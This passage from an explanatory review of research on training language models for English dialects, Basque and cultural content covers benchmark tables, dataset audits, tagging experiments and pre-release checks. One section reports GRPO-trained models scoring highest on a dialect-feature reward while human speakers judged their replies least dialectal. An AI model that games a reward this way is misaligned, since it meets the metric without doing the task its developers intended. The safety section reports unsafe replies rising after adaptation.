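| Model and test | Original | After continued pre-training | After tuning | After DPO |
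|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, GLUE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, VALUE | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GLUE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, VALUE | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 44.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, GLUE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, VALUE | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 | 45.1 |

The earlier stages changed these scores most, but continued pre-training lowered all of them. Tuning then returned Llama's VALUE score to about where it started and raised Qwen's well above its starting point, but Gemma's did not recover. Every tuned model in these comparisons had first gone through continued pre-training, so the results can't show whether the dialect text helped. Some other scores improved. For example, Qwen's score for recognising sentiment in British, Indian and Australian English rose from 86.1 to 89.9 after continued pre-training.

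Heavy repetition of the training data may have caused some of the losses. The paper lists 64,000 training steps with a batch size of 512. If that means 512 passages of even 100 tokens each, the model went through the 20 million tokens about 165 times.

Preference training also harmed general skills in some cases. On a set of hard reasoning problems, GRPO lowered Llama's score from 45.6 to 30.7, while DPO raised Qwen's from 53.7 to 74.2. Painter and colleagues could not explain Qwen's gain, which didn't recur in the other models.

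### Dialect writing and the wrong reward

To assess the writing, two speakers of each variety compared pairs of Llama's replies to 25 everyday prompts and chose the one in each pair that sounded more dialectal. The table shows how often they chose the first version named, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Indian | Northern British | Australian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on dialect examples, against ordinary tuning | 84% | 87% | 48% |
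| GRPO for one variety, against general GRPO | 71% | 85% | 34% |
| GRPO for one variety, against dialect tuning alone | 55% | 38% | 46% |

Including dialect examples in tuning made the Indian and Northern British replies sound clearly more dialectal. Adding GRPO made no consistent difference, and speakers judged 70 of 150 pairs in that comparison to be ties. In a separate count, dialect features were very rare before the tuning stage, so the dialect came from the tuning examples. Preference training then mostly redistributed those features.

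GRPO achieved the highest reward for dialect features in all three models, but the speakers who compared the three forms of preference training judged its replies the least dialectal. The atlas records which features exist in a variety, and a reply can contain several of them without sounding like a speaker of that variety. For example, one Northern British reply described advice that helps decisions "align with me core values", which puts an authentic possessive "me" in otherwise ordinary chatbot prose.

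These percentages are rough because only two speakers judged the replies in each variety, and their agreement was modest. The speakers also judged which reply sounded more dialectal, not which they would prefer to receive.

Several advantages of English may not carry over to Sylheti or Darija. The three models had already learned from vast amounts of English, so they only had to learn how the dialects differ from it. English also has matched collections for many countries, the atlas of features, and software that converts standard text into dialect. Painter and colleagues acknowledge that other languages would need new versions of all these resources. Without such software, speakers would have to write thousands of examples, though these would probably sound more natural than converted text.

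The English corpus is also fairly formal, with court proceedings and scripted broadcasts, whereas a Sylheti collection would contain more everyday speech. Painter and colleagues cite a study of Québec French in which continued pre-training narrowed the dialect gap with limited damage. This result is encouraging, but French, like English, has a lot of available text. The risks of forgetting and of rewarding the wrong features probably apply in any language.

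### How much cultural content each stage contains

Even if pre-training includes local material, later training stages may contain very little of it. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets. The model marked each item as cultural or not, using the categories knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias, plus a general one. It also recorded the item's subject and any country the item depended on.

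| Stage and dataset | Items labelled | Cultural | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text (CulturaX) | 860,000 | 65.0% | 0.1% |
| Instruction data (Dolci) | 1,510,000 | 12.1% | 42.1% |
| Preference data (UltraFeedback) | 62,000 | 17.9% | 3.9% |
| Reasoning data (OpenThoughts) | 110,000 | 0.8% | 88.9% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline in the share of cultural content from stage to stage, but preference data has a higher share than the instruction data that precedes it. The difference in the amount of mathematics explains this exception. If the instruction data had the same mix of subjects as the preference data, its cultural share would be about 19.6%, compared with 17.9% for the preference data. With the subject mix held constant, the share therefore falls slightly between these two stages, though not in every subject.

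The mix of subjects also explains much of the larger drop in cultural content from pre-training to instruction data. If CulturaX had the same mix of subjects as Dolci, about 35% of it would count as cultural, so the mix would account for 30 points of the 53-point difference between them.

The other 23 points may come partly from how the researchers counted. They labelled whole web pages of up to 5,000 tokens, but only the prompts in the post-training data, and longer texts have more chances to mention something cultural. Suppose every 100-token passage in either dataset has a 5% chance of doing so. A page of 20 passages would then count as cultural 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a prompt of two passages only 10% of the time. The gap in this hypothetical example is as large as the real one, even though both datasets have the same cultural density.

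The pre-training sample also gave small languages extra weight. It included 100,000 English documents and up to 10,000 in each other language, so English made up only about 12% of it, far less than in CulturaX or most training mixes. The cultural share at first rose as the researchers added other languages, so it would probably have been below 65% in a sample with natural proportions.

The model's cultural labels are uncertain. On 100 prompts in each of seven language groups, their agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.11 to 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four datasets also come from different projects, so they don't show what happened to any one model.

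Real conversations provide a fairer comparison because the researchers labelled only the users' side. In ShareLM, a collection of chats that users donated, 23.9% of the items were cultural, about twice the share in the instruction data. The shortage isn't inevitable, since 68% of the volunteers' prompts in the Aya Dataset were cultural. The evidence supports the claim that popular instruction and reasoning datasets contain little cultural material, largely because they contain so much maths, but it doesn't establish a steady decline.

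### Which countries the cultural text describes

The same labels show which countries the cultural pages in CulturaX describe. The table gives the largest shares for some of the languages.

| Language | Largest shares of cultural pages |
|---|---|
| Arabic | Egypt 18.7%, Saudi Arabia 10.8%, Morocco 5.7%, Iraq 4.8%, Syria 4.7% |
| English | United States 18.1%, India 8.3%, United Kingdom 4.5%, Australia 4.4% |
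| Spanish | Spain 31.5%, Mexico 13.5%, Argentina 12.5%, Colombia 4.5% |
| Portuguese | Brazil 74.1%, Portugal 10.7% |
| German | Germany 63.3%, Austria 8.8%, Switzerland 5.8% |
| Amharic | Ethiopia 73.4%, Turkey 2.9%, Eritrea 2.4% |

Spain's share is more than twice Mexico's, although its population is well under half the size. In Arabic, the ratio of Egypt's share to Morocco's is close to the ratio of their populations. India ranked first across all languages, probably partly because the sampling allowed up to 10,000 documents from each Indian language. Like the country labels in the corpus audit, these labels don't distinguish dialects.

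### Does post-training erase local knowledge?

Post-training on a dataset with little cultural content doesn't necessarily make a model forget cultural knowledge. Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much knowledge post-training overwrites. The Basque experiments test this more directly, because one set of models was trained on Basque text first and on general instructions afterwards.

Training on Basque text raised the base model's score on local facts from 43.7% to 65.7%. Instruction tuning then lowered it to between 61.6% and 63.2%, depending on the language of the instructions. This erased 11–18% of the gain. That loss is worth avoiding, but the model kept most of its local knowledge. Several long stages of maths and coding training might cause more forgetting, though the Basque study didn't test that.

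### Cultural examples and cultural markers

Sahu and colleagues tried two remedies on Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 languages, which gave 3.1 million examples. In one experiment, they tuned the finished model further on only the 15% of examples labelled as cultural. In the other, they tuned the base model on all the examples, with and without markers for culture, country, subject and task. The table shows changes in percentage points.

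| Test | Extra tuning on cultural examples | Adding markers to all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms (NormAd) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Everyday facts (BLEnD) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Bias (BBQ) | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| Maths (MGSM) | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge (Global-MMLU) | −1.6 | +2.3 |

Tuning on cultural examples barely helped, probably because the examples were translations of English prompts and contained few facts about the places the tests covered. The tuning also left out the maths and other general material that might have prevented forgetting.

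Purpose-built data did better in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (Nyandwi, Song and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used facts from Wikidata, a public database, to build questions about pictures of people, places and objects from 42 countries. They trained a model on these questions and 5.8 million general examples. Its average score over seven tests rose by 5 points, with no loss on general tasks. Its score on one of the seven, a test of recognising people and things, rose by 15 points, and the average gain on the other six was 3.3. Wikidata covers famous buildings far better than village customs, but the result shows that it helps to add new facts while keeping general material in the training data.

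The markers gave the model no new facts. Cohere's *The Culture Funnel* (2026), the research lab's own summary of the work, explains that they make existing cultural content more explicit without making the data more cultural. The slight drop on everyday facts fits that description. The gain on norms could mean that markers helped the model use knowledge it already had, but it depends heavily on how the model answered:

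| How the model answered NormAd | Without markers | With markers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several languages, directly | 65.4 | 73.4 | +8.0 |
| English, directly | 72.6 | 75.4 | +2.8 |
| Several languages, step by step | 68.6 | 64.7 | −3.9 |
| English, step by step | 70.6 | 66.9 | −3.7 |

The headline gain of 8 points is the best of the four results, which average 0.8 points. In training, each reply began with its markers, so the model may have learned to identify the country and question type before answering. That would help when it answered directly and add little when it could already reason step by step. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the markers lowered the step-by-step scores.

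The bias result is also weak evidence about cultural knowledge. Many BBQ questions ask who did something when the text doesn't reveal it, so a model can answer correctly just by reading carefully. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. To test whether markers bring out hidden knowledge, researchers could first identify facts that the base model can complete in a passage but can't recall when asked. If markers improved recall of only those facts, Cohere's explanation would be much more convincing.

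Markers take little work to add, so they are worth trying on a dialect collection that already has reliable labels, but they can't supply cultural knowledge that is missing from the training data, such as a wedding custom.

### Checks before release

A team should run the same tests before and after training, because a model can improve on a dialect while getting worse at other tasks. The tests should include the paired dialect and standard questions and the local questions described earlier, plus some maths and general knowledge questions in English and neighbouring languages. The team should also test the original model with a prompt that names the dialect. If the prompt works as well as the new training, the team can release the prompt instead of a new model.

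Safety should be tested separately after adaptation. Sainz and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model harmful requests in Basque before and after adaptation, and unsafe replies rose from 8% to 24%. They suggest that the original model often failed to understand the requests and so gave harmless answers. That can't explain the rise from 4% to 16% in English. The percentages are consistent with only 25 harmful requests per language, in which case the English rise is from one unsafe reply to four. The larger model became safer in Basque after adaptation.

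Dialect speakers have to judge the writing, because automatic labels can be wrong most of the time. The variety classifier in *DiaLLM* labelled over 80% of the Northern British replies as Australian. The judges should include people who rarely write the standard variety, since most of the judges in the Basque study had degrees.

The team also has to ask whether people want replies in dialect. Painter and colleagues argue that speakers should have the option, even if many never use it. In the study by Oh and colleagues, speakers of several English varieties mostly preferred replies with fewer dialect features. Near Sylhet, the team could show people 20 replies in Standard Bengali, light Sylheti and strong Sylheti, and ask which they would choose for a chat, a letter to an official and medical advice. If most want a model that understands Sylheti and answers in Standard Bengali, the team can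 skip training it to write in dialect and work on local knowledge instead.
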